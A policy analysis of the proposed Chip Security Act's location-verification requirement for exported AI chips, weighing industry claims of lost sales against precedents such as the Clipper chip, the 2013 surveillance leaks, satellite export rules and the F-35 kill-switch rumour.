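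Stewart Baker, then the National Security Agency's top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's argument that key escrow would hurt sales abroad. He thought escrow might have become acceptable in other countries if each had held the keys for products sold there. Industry's argument had some support, since the European Commission rejected key escrow in 1997 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. But the US government gave up before anyone could find out how many sales companies would have lost under a mandate.

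Clipper resembles a kill switch more than a location check, because it gave a government real power over the customer's device. A location check would not let anyone read the owner's data. Clipper's customers also had many more alternatives than AI companies do. A 1993 industry survey found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, and customers could also make phone calls without encryption.

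### The 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected data from American internet companies. The leak gave foreign customers evidence that the US government could reach data they stored with American suppliers, although it did not change any product or impose any rule.

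In August 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, forecast in *The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry* that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016. The low estimate assumed that they would lose about 10% of the foreign market to European or Asian rivals, according to Out-Law, and the high estimate assumed 20%. ITIF based these percentages partly on a survey in which 10% of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider.

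Later that month the research company Forrester suggested in *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* that the loss could reach $180 billion if customers cared more about government spying than about the benefits of the cloud. The total included $80 billion for cloud companies and $100 billion for companies that manage other firms' computer systems, according to eWeek's *NSA Snooping Likely to Damage U.S. Cloud Services Industry*. The condition soon disappeared from the public debate. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms*, for example, cites a range of $22 billion to $180 billion for cloud companies alone.

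In 2015 Forrester surveyed foreign customers and cut its estimate of losses to $47 billion over three years. In its estimate, most of the loss fell on traditional outsourcing companies and just over $500 million on cloud services. The cloud figure is less than 1% of the $80 billion Forrester had suggested two years earlier, and about 2% of ITIF's low figure. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* reports that fewer than a third of non-American companies had moved data away from American partners.

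ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015), by contrast, predicted that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but did not give a new total. Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the report, told Fortune (2015) that the losses had no end in sight. ITIF and Forrester disagree less than it seems, because ITIF was now counting the whole technology industry. Forrester's $47 billion is also more than $35 billion, though its cloud figure is tiny.

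American cloud companies grew quickly throughout this period. Amazon's annual cloud sales, for example, rose from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. CSIS names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as leading examples of the companies that now run much of the world's cloud and AI infrastructure. Their growth rules out a collapse in sales, but they could still have lost some foreign business. If a company's foreign sales would have quadrupled without the leak, and distrust reduced them by 10%, they would still have grown to 3.6 times their old level.

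A better test would compare the sales of American suppliers with those of similar foreign ones before and after June 2013, but no published study appears to do this. *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, 2015) studied how news events between June 2013 and March 2014 affected companies financially, and whether investors cared. Investors' reactions show their expectations, not what customers bought. A panellist quoted by Lawfare noted that some affected companies' share prices had risen and others had fallen.

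The evidence of damage is stronger for suppliers of network equipment, especially in China. Cisco reported a 10% drop in revenue in late 2013 and partly blamed a backlash there, according to The Cipher Brief. Qualcomm, IBM, Microsoft and HP also reported falling sales in China, according to Business Insider. But China already had a reason to retaliate, because the leak came eight months after American concerns about backdoors in Huawei's equipment, which led to Huawei's exclusion from US government contracts. China used the leak as an additional justification for favouring its own technology, much as it may have used the allegation of a backdoor in the H20.

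Some governments elsewhere also turned away from American suppliers. Business Insider cites Germany, which dropped the telecoms company Verizon, and Brazil, which chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's. ITIF complained that other countries were using anger about surveillance as cover for protectionism, so even ITIF did not think distrust explained every lost sale.

Commercial customers' reaction to the leak is probably the best available guide to how cloud companies in friendly countries would react to a location check. Most of those customers kept their American suppliers, even though the spying was real and the documents were public. The reaction to a kill switch could be much stronger, because cloud customers can encrypt their files before uploading them, but the owner of an AI chip has no similar protection against a kill switch.

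### Export rules for satellites

In the mid-1990s two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped Chinese engineers work out why rockets carrying their satellites had failed. American officials worried that the advice could also improve China's missiles. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons, from 1999. The rules also covered American parts inside foreign satellites. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that satellites had been under ITAR for most of the period since 1976, and under the Commerce Department's lighter rules for only about three years.

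American satellite makers' share of world revenue then fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), which repeats figures from a 2007 government study. Other sources give very different numbers:

- The Space Review describes a fall from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50% afterwards.
- Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* gives a share of 45% in 2000, down 30 percentage points.
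- Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), citing the industry's own association, gives 61% for the same year, and 41% for 2005.

The sources agree that the share fell, but an analyst could make the fall look half as large again by choosing a different series.

According to Hoffner, the American share had begun to recover by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, which was higher than before the rules changed. Satellites were still under ITAR at that point, because Congress's decision to loosen the rules did not take effect until November 2014. Many people had thought the loss was permanent. William Reinsch, a former export-control official who by then led a trade group, told Via Satellite (2011) that this was "market share that is permanently lost".

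Hoffner argues that the rules did not cause most of the fall either. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so most satellites launched in 2000 and 2001 would have been ordered before the stricter rules applied. The telecoms crash then bankrupted several American satellite companies, while Europe and China were building up their space industries for their own reasons.

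This is a good argument against blaming ITAR for the whole 22-point fall, but it does not show that the rules were harmless. Hoffner accepts that the American share in 2013 might have been higher without them. The delay between order and launch also affects the recovery figures, since some of the satellites counted in 2013 were ordered around 2007.

Government surveys estimated the losses. In the 2007 study, companies attributed to ITAR an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of foreign sales at the time. The 2014 survey found total losses of $988 million to $2 billion between 2009 and 2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. A trade association put satellite makers' losses much higher, at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the 2007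 study's figure.

The surveys are useful because they asked individual companies what they lost. But many of these companies wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and two American bidders could both report losing the same contract. Companies could also miss contracts that foreign customers never offered them. Even an accurate total would overstate the harm to the country, because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains, the cost to the US economy is usually only a fraction of the lost export sales.

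European companies tried to profit from the rules by selling "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing them in 2002. Their main attraction was that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets, and Chinese satellite operators stopped buying anything subject to American export rules, according to The Space Review.

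Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006). The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, so if the shares count satellites at launch, as the industry's revenue figures do, none of that growth came from ITAR-free models.

The label was also partly false. American investigators found that the most profitable ITAR-free model had always contained controlled American parts, for which some suppliers had failed to get export licences. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013. A chipmaker that advertised "tracking-free" chips could face a similar problem if it relied on American components or design software.

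Some of the losses seem to have lasted, mainly among makers of parts. In the 2014 survey, 257 organisations said that export controls had encouraged foreign companies to avoid American space products or design them out, and 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. One company described itself as "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. A European manufacturer that has paid to develop its own navigation sensor has little reason to go back to the American one, and it can sell its sensor to others. China also remained closed to American satellite makers, but by then because of American law.

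Like the Chip Security Act, the satellite rules applied to exports generally, so an American company could not offer foreign customers an unrestricted version. But much of the damage came from slow, complicated or refused licences, and a location check would not necessarily delay a sale. If the checks made Commerce more willing to approve exports, they could reduce the kind of loss satellite makers complained about.

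### The F-35 and the rumoured kill switch

In early March 2025, news outlets across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies, according to The War Zone. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a kill switch, and Belgium's defence chief said, "We have no indication that this is possible." But Air Data News' *Pentagon denies existence of “kill switch” on F-35 fighter* reports that the jet depends on American spare parts, maintenance and upgrades. Without them, it could stay in service for a while but would become less able to defend itself.

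Forecasts of the cost were vague. Defense Mirror's *Lockheed Martin Faces Billions in F-35 Cuts Under U.S. Policy Shift* warned of billions of dollars in lost business. Switzerland agreed in 2022 to pay $6.25 billion for 36 aircraft, or about $174 million each. At that price, just a dozen cancellations would cost Lockheed about $2 billion. The whole Swiss order was equal to about 9% of Lockheed's backlog, which was 408 aircraft in January 2025, according to *There Is No Kill Switch*.

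CSIS says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered or backed away from F-35 purchases, partly because they worried about American control through software. News reports on Spain and Switzerland emphasise other reasons. In August 2025, after President Trump had criticised its military spending, Spain ruled out the F-35 in favour of European aircraft, one of which it was helping to develop. Switzerland was arguing with Washington about tariffs and the jet's rising price, according to Fortune (2025).

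Portugal and Canada are better examples of distrust. Both reconsidered buying the F-35 because they doubted that the United States would remain a predictable ally, according to *NATO countries are having second thoughts about buying America's F-35* (Ma, 2025). Canada's new prime minister ordered a review of the purchase, though Canada had already committed money for its first 16 jets. Trump had started a trade war with Canada and threatened to make it the 51st state, the Arizona Daily Star reports. Canada therefore would have had reasons to look elsewhere even if it had been certain that the jet had no kill switch.

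No public estimate separates the effect of the rumour from that of these disputes. In the first five months, Spain was the only one of the four countries to rule out the F-35, and the reports of its decision don't mention a kill switch. Fighter contracts take years to negotiate, so a short period with few cancellations is weak evidence that the rumour did no harm.

The F-35 is a good comparison for AI chips bought by governments. Its buyers depend on software from an American supplier, and the alternatives are generally less advanced. But F-35 buyers already accept more dependence than most chip buyers do. An AI chip can run for years without American spare parts, so adding a kill switch would greatly increase Washington's leverage over its owner. A kill switch in an F-35 would add less leverage, because Washington could already ground the fleet eventually by withholding parts. F-35 buyers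 also have more at stake, since a country might lose a war if its fighters stopped working, while most owners of AI chips would lose money.

### Where losses lasted

The table compares the main forecasts with what happened later.

| Case | Forecast or claimed loss | Later evidence | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | $44 billion over five years for key escrow, derived from figures in Gregg's article, which McCullagh forwarded | No measured loss; only one product used the chip | Export controls on strong encryption |
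| 2013 disclosures: cloud | $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016 (ITIF); $80 billion (eWeek, on Forrester's forecast) | Just over $500 million over three years, based on a customer survey (Forrester) | Rapid growth of the whole market |
| 2013 disclosures: network equipment | No separate forecast | Cisco's revenue fell 10% in late 2013 (The Cipher Brief) | China's support for its own suppliers; the dispute over Huawei |
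| Satellites | Market share "permanently lost" (Via Satellite); $20.8 billion over 1999–2009 (SpacePolicyOnline) | Share fell from 63% to 41%, then reached 69% in 2013; companies reported losing $588 million a year in 2003–06 | Telecoms crash; growth of European and Chinese industries |
| F-35 | "Billions" (Defense Mirror) | Spain ruled it out by August 2025; no measured total | Tariffs; price; doubts about American support for NATO |

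Losses lasted longest where customers could find or develop a good substitute. European companies could already build satellites, and the rules gave them years to replace American parts. Cloud customers had fewer alternatives as large or as cheap, and most stayed. Nvidia's position outside China is currently closer to that of the cloud companies, but a ten-year mandate would give rivals much more time to catch up.

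Governments reacted more visibly than private companies. Most of the clearest examples involve China, Germany, Brazil, Spain or Canada, and each of these governments could accept a worse or more expensive product for political reasons. Private customers tended to complain in surveys and then keep buying. State-backed AI projects are therefore a more likely source of lost sales than commercial cloud companies. But governments also had more reasons other than distrust to stop buying, so their decisions are the hardest to attribute to it.

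The harm to American vendors also depended on whether customers could avoid the rule without changing supplier. Customers could ignore Clipper and buy other American encryption, which limited both the harm to vendors and the chip's usefulness to the police. Satellite customers could avoid ITAR only by avoiding American parts. The Chip Security Act would be closer to the satellite rules, unless Commerce let wary customers choose an audit instead of a check on the chip itself.

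Four cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since people remember them because of the arguments they caused. Disputes that cost vendors almost nothing are less likely to become famous, so a base rate for lost sales drawn from these four would probably be too high.

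## Why Nvidia and its trade associations oppose mandates

Industry groups supplied many of the multibillion-dollar forecasts in the encryption and satellite disputes, but opponents of the Chip Security Act have been vaguer. Seven trade associations (in a July 2025 joint letter), Nvidia (in an August 2025 essay) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, in a March 2026 statement) all warned that compulsory features could damage trust in American technology. None of the three documents includes a figure for lost sales.

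### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published its essay five days after China's internet regulator summoned it, so the company was partly trying to reassure customers about chips it had already sold. It was also answering American policymakers who wanted a way to disable chips remotely. Nvidia argued that a kill switch would give attackers a single target. Engineers usually protect a system with several layers so that one failure can't bring it all down, but if one command can stop every chip, an attacker only has to steal or forge that command. Nvidia listed MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain its processors, though the Act would cover only chips for data centres.

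Nvidia also called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". A company can't rewire a chip that it has already shipped, but it can sometimes work around a fault. The industry dealt with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that Nvidia mentions, largely through software updates, which slowed some computers down. A kill switch would be harder to work around, because a vendor could not simply patch out a feature that the law required.

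These are good arguments against a kill switch, but they are much weaker against a location check in firmware, which the essay doesn't directly discuss.

| Nvidia's objection | Remote disabling | Timed location check in firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get a single target | Strong: they could stop many chips at once | Weaker: they could learn where chips are or cause false alarms |
| The flaw is permanent | Strong if the switch is in the silicon | Weak: the vendor can update firmware |
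| The owner loses control | Strong | Partial: the owner can't refuse the check but keeps the use of the chip |
| Customers lose trust | Probably strong | Unclear: depends on what buyers believe the check can do |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also opposes the bill, makes a better security argument against location checks. American government agencies and allied armed forces use the same chips that vendors export, so an attacker who found a flaw in the checking software might learn where sensitive computers are, or break into them and do something worse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the check would use secure channels that Nvidia's chips already have. Using those channels would reduce the extra risk but not remove it, since any new code can contain mistakes.

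Nvidia did leave room for some monitoring, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Fund quotes this line in defence of location checks but leaves out the word "optional". A check that Congress required would not be optional, so Nvidia's exception wouldn't cover it. The Fund also says the chip's owner would control the software. A smuggler who owned the chip could then switch the software off, and the check would work only if somebody investigated chips that stopped responding.

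### What the trade associations add

The seven associations, which included SIA and TechNet, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 July 2025, warning that the bill could undermine global trust in American technology. The warning was reasonable, since ten days later China cited American calls for tracking in its case against Nvidia. But most of the letter was about whether the checks would work.

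The associations objected that nobody had tested location checks on a global scale or against people trying to defeat them. This is a fair criticism of demonstrations on a few cooperating machines. The associations wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, to review the technology before Congress required anything. The Fund calls this a Catch-22 because opponents block deployment and then cite the lack of it as evidence that the checks won't work. Commerce could avoid this by first requiring the checks on exports to two or three countries, which would test them against real smugglers before most buyers had to use them.

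Some of the other objections were weaker. The associations worried about tracking tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in circulation, but the Act would not cover most installed chips. They also noted that location checks can't detect Chinese companies using chips abroad over the internet. That limits the benefit of a check but doesn't add to its cost. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commerce has since issued separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia plans to apply worldwide.

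The following March, SIA (2026) said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". "On-chip" fitted the bill as introduced better than the version the committee approved later that month, which let Commerce accept audits instead. SIA also called the features costly. It can hardly have meant the servers for a location check, since CSIS's highest estimate for them, $12.5 million a year, is less than 0.02% of what Nvidia earned from data centres in one recent quarter. It may have meant stronger features, or the lost trust it mentions in the same sentence.

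The Center for Cybersecurity Policy comes closest to explaining how vendors would lose sales. It argues that extra components, power use and processing would make American chips less attractive and, together with worries about privacy and sovereignty, could push countries towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. ITI reasons similarly when it warns about "tracking-free" chips. But a location check in software would need no extra components on the chip, so most of the predicted loss would have to come from worries about privacy and sovereignty. The Center doesn't estimate how much market share American companies would lose.

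The figures may be missing because customers raised concerns in confidence, or because they didn't raise many. SIA could help settle this by asking its members how many foreign customers have mentioned tracking, how many have asked for written assurances and how many have delayed an order. Satellite makers answered similar questions in government surveys, and their answers, though probably biased, were much more useful than a general warning about trust.

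### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

Supporters of the bill answer the claim of infeasibility mainly by citing Nvidia's own statements. The Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", but doesn't give a date or source for the quote. Transformer also reports that Nvidia said its chips can already gather the data such a check would need.

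In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is the only source for this account. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm.

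Foster would benefit politically if people believed him, but his account is plausible. Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, its optional monitoring software, 11 months earlier. The account doesn't necessarily contradict SIA, which represents many chipmakers, some of which might find the work harder than Nvidia would. "We can do this" also doesn't establish how well the check would resist a determined smuggler.

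Foster's account provides even less evidence about lost sales, because an engineer can be certain that a location check will work without knowing whether a ministry in Jakarta will still buy the chip.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Foster proposed something similar in May 2025. Nvidia therefore has some reason to fear that if it helps build a location check, lawmakers will ask for an off-switch next, and foreign buyers could fear the same.

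### How to weigh a vendor's word

A vendor knows things about its customers that outside researchers can't easily find out, such as who has asked about tracking and what they want in their contracts. It also gains from exaggerating the cost of rules it would have to follow. Nvidia has a further conflict of interest because, as the Fund points out, companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. An effective check could therefore cost Nvidia sales it would be embarrassed to defend.

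The risk of making a false statement depends on the setting. Executives certify a company's securities filings, and investors can sue over misleading ones. Lying to Congress under oath also carries a serious penalty, although a witness can still choose words carefully. An essay or a lobbying letter carries much less risk.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A lot of evidence could have emerged in those 19 months, so his change of position doesn't prove that the earlier remark was dishonest. But an analyst who relied on the earlier one would have concluded that location checks had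 almost nothing to detect.

Filings are biased in a different way, because lawyers tend to list anything that might go wrong in the risk section, usually without probabilities, so that nobody can accuse the company of hiding a danger. A sentence saying that foreign governments "may" reject chips with tracking or disabling features would therefore be weak evidence of lost sales. It would be much stronger evidence if the company said that a particular government had rejected them, or cut its revenue forecast for that reason. The passage on Chinese pressure in Nvidia's annual report isn't evidence of this stronger kind, because it doesn't mention backdoors.

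Private technical advice falls somewhere in between. Engineers may be franker with a lawmaker's office than their company is in a press release, but they face little penalty for being wrong, and the public hears only what the lawmaker remembers. Foster's account would deserve much more weight if Nvidia confirmed it or if notes of the meetings became public.

### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

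On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for non-American "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Less than 16 months earlier, Nvidia had defended monitoring software by saying it was optional. The new requirement is still software, and Nvidia has not reversed its opposition to kill switches. But a neocloud in Malaysia may see little difference between the new requirement and the timed check in the Act, because it can't refuse either one and the US government can use the results of both.

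Nvidia's requirement that overseas neoclouds track GPU locations makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least with cooperative customers. It also suggests that Nvidia doesn't expect to lose many neoclouds over tracking. However, Nvidia announced it three days before Huang testified, and may have been willing to lose some sales to avoid a harsher law. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. If that is right, it is around 1% or less of the tens of millions of chips and servers in the associations' letter, so their point about scale still holds.

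Nvidia's change of leadership probably doesn't explain the new policy. Huang was away for less than three weeks. His resignation took effect on 12 November (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*), and by the day of the announcement he was "newly reinstated" (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia also seems to have started tightening its rules before he left. In early November, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) cited a report that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

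Political pressure is a more likely cause. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows senators from both parties questioning Huang about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Nvidia has a new board committee on export controls and now wants a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. These changes may make the company more cooperative, but they don't amount to support for the Act. The November announcement expressed confidence in Congress to decide which chips can go to countries of concern and in what quantities, which is a different question from whether every exported chip should have location verification.

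*NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026), an article on the announcement from the Thai news site PostToday, reported that Nvidia was preparing a way to shut chips down remotely as well as track their location. No other report seems to confirm the shutdown claim, and it would contradict Nvidia's essay. But a data-centre operator in Bangkok who read the article might well ask Nvidia for assurances or a discount.

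### How the bill changed while industry opposed it

Congress has already made the bill easier for chipmakers to accept. The table compares the May 2025 text with the U.S. House's July 2025 draft and the March 2026 committee version, which Rehman quotes.

| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce to impose the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
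| What the mechanism must do | Verify a chip's location | Verify a chip's location | Show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, as far as practicable |
| Accepted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, with no examples | Audits, certifications by US companies, timed replies, or other ways of verifying location | About four options, including audits and timed replies |

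In other concessions, the July draft limited the requirement to products for AI data centres and exempted companies that only manufacture chips for others. It also proposed faster licensing for chips with stronger security features, to reward vendors for adding them.

The March version then reduced what a mechanism has to prove. If a reseller moved a chip from Malaysia to Indonesia without permission, a mechanism could miss the move and still meet the requirement, as long as Indonesia was not a destination of concern. Meeting the requirement would take less precise evidence, so it should need fewer servers and produce fewer false alarms.

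Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from SIA, lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but the associations' joint letter can't have caused the first deadline to double from 180 days to one year, because the draft with the longer deadline is dated six days before the letter. Lobbyists may have made the same points earlier in private. The drafters may also have decided that 180 days was too short for Commerce to write workable rules.

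Some of these changes could reduce lost sales without making the Act much weaker. A foreign ministry that would never let its chips respond to an American server might accept an auditor, and a longer deadline gives vendors time to explain the check to customers. Other changes mostly postpone the requirement.

### What delay would cost

If Congress had passed the original text in December 2025, Commerce would have had to impose the requirement by June 2026. If Congress instead passes a version with the one-year deadline in December 2026, the date becomes December 2027, 18 months later. Slower passage accounts for 12 of those months and the longer deadline for the other six.

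Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled over two years, or about 19,000 a month. At that rate, smugglers would move nearly 340,000 chips during an 18-month delay, and another 450,000 if Congress also waited for a two-year NIST review. Location checks would have stopped only some of these shipments, and industry opposition is only one reason bills move slowly, so these figures are a high estimate of the smuggling that opposition allows, and they shouldn't be added to a vendor's lost profit.

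The delay would continue after the Act passed if vendors were reluctant to carry it out. Chips normally accept only firmware signed by their vendor, so Commerce can't write the update itself. A reluctant vendor could push for yearly audits instead of timed replies, support only its newest chips, or set the limit for a suspicious reply so loosely that the check rarely raised an alarm. Each of these would technically be progress, and officials without access to the firmware would struggle to show that the vendor could have done better.

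The bill's wording may give vendors another way to resist, because the March text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". A company without a working check by that date could argue that Commerce had no power to require one, so it has a reason to work slowly until then. Nvidia would struggle to make this argument now that it requires Fleet Intelligence from some of its customers, but a smaller chipmaker might not.

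A long dispute could also make buyers trust American chips less, partly because opponents of the bill make some of the most alarming statements about it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that American manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, citing the Senate bill's clause on modifying smuggled chips. That clause at first ordered only a study. Chinese state media could quote the Center's sentence as they quoted CNAS in 2025. Buyers also can't judge a mechanism that Commerce hasn't chosen yet, and some may put off orders until they know whether it will involve an auditor, a location check or something harsher.

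## Sales that verification could protect, add or remove

Supporters of the Chip Security Act predict that it would increase American chip sales, because a government that can check where chips are may license exports it would otherwise refuse. This is plausible, but no country or company seems to have gained better access to American chips mainly because of location checks. Any gain depends on regulators relaxing a restriction in return. They promised to do this in January 2025 but abandoned the promise within four months.

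### From a location check to a licence

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, and Commerce is inclined to refuse a licence because it fears that the chips will end up in China. A location check adds this sale only if:

1. the check reliably shows that the chips are still outside China, and officials believe it;
2. officials have no other reason to refuse, such as concern about who would use the chips in Malaysia;
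3. officials then approve the licence;
4. the company still wants the chips with the check, and the vendor could not have sold them to someone else.

Engineers can test the check, and the vendor can ask the company whether it objects to the check. But approval depends on regulators keeping a promise, and a working check does not oblige them to. They could collect the extra information and still refuse, or tighten the rules if the checks revealed more smuggling than they expected.

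If everything went well, the vendor would gain $250 million in revenue, or about $180 million in gross profit at Nvidia's usual margin of about 72%. A licence that merely came three months sooner would be worth much less, about $5 million, which is the value of receiving the $250 million that much earlier at an interest rate of 8%. Nvidia would also gain less while its chips are scarce, because it could sell most of the chips that were refused a licence to other customers.

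Verification could add some sales even if licensing policy stayed the same. A vendor that fears prosecution may turn away a customer it could legally supply but knows little about, and a location check would make that customer less risky. The vendor might still hesitate unless regulators said that passing the check counted as reasonable care.

### What supporters predict

Senator Cotton has made this argument since he introduced the bill, when he said that better security would let the US "continue to expand access to U.S. technology" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, 2025). In a March 2026 letter, he and Representative Huizenga told the Commerce Secretary that new methods against diversion would "open new markets" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). They didn't name the markets or estimate the sales.

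ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026) reports that six companies sent a letter to congressional leaders in June 2026, arguing that verification would make chipmakers and customers more confident that they were following the rules. The companies said this could lead to more sales, faster approvals, larger deals and access to more markets. *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD database, describes all six as technology-tracking firms.

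Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, identifies three of the companies as GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). It reports that the letter included an acknowledgement that the companies would benefit because they develop location-tracking technology. GeoComply markets its service specifically for chip exports in *Location verification for export controls*. Multibeam's interest is less obvious because tracking is not its only business. NIST lists it as due to receive up to $140 million in federal money for technology that stacks and connects chips.

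These companies may know a lot about whether location checks work, but they have no special knowledge of what Commerce would license. Their prediction of higher sales deserves about as much weight as the trade associations' prediction of lower ones, since both groups have money at stake.

Burga offers a more concrete mechanism, conditional export controls, in which the government restricts secure chips less than ordinary ones. Under the rules of early 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Burga proposed lowering the limit to 200 in countries where smuggling was a concern, such as Malaysia and Thailand, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. A vendor could initially qualify with a timed location check.

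With certification, vendors could sell each customer up to 1,500 more chips per year than under a limit of 200 for everyone, worth $37.5 million at $25,000 each. This would protect sales from a new restriction but add none compared with the rules that already existed, which let the customer buy 1,700 chips. Burga says his plan tightens the controls on less secure chips and doesn't loosen any.

Burga's precedent is a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise this. But a company that met the encryption standard knew that it qualified, whereas Burga would let officials judge each chip model and revoke its certificate later. This discretion is reasonable because officials can't write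 exact specifications for technology that doesn't exist yet, but it makes the reward harder for a vendor to count on.

The Chip Security Act is even vaguer about rewards. The June 2026 amendment from Huizenga (2026) directs the Secretary of Commerce to "develop incentives" for companies to adopt security mechanisms. Faster licensing could be one incentive, but the clause doesn't require it.

### Who has received better access

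The US government once promised access to advanced chips in return for verification. A January 2025 rule was designed to let buyers and countries that accepted certain security conditions obtain large clusters of these chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. One type of authorisation required data-centre operators to be able to verify that their chips had not left the approved country, and Burga notes that it mentioned timed location checks.

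Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. That month, BIS announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). The limit of 1,700 chips was part of that rule. A vendor that had rushed to build location checks would have lost its reward before earning anything from it.

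The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gained easier access to advanced chips in July 2026, but apparently for reasons other than verification. Its government and approved companies, including the Emirati AI company G42, no longer need licences for these chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department cited the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which exceed $1 trillion. Companies may have accepted security conditions to win approval. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* names the UAE as a key hub for chip diversion, so Washington seems to have relaxed its controls for diplomatic reasons despite that risk.

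China is a clearer case of conditional licensing. Since January 2026, BIS has considered H200 exports to China case by case rather than presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States, and show that it has safeguards covering customers' identities and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. By November, the US had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

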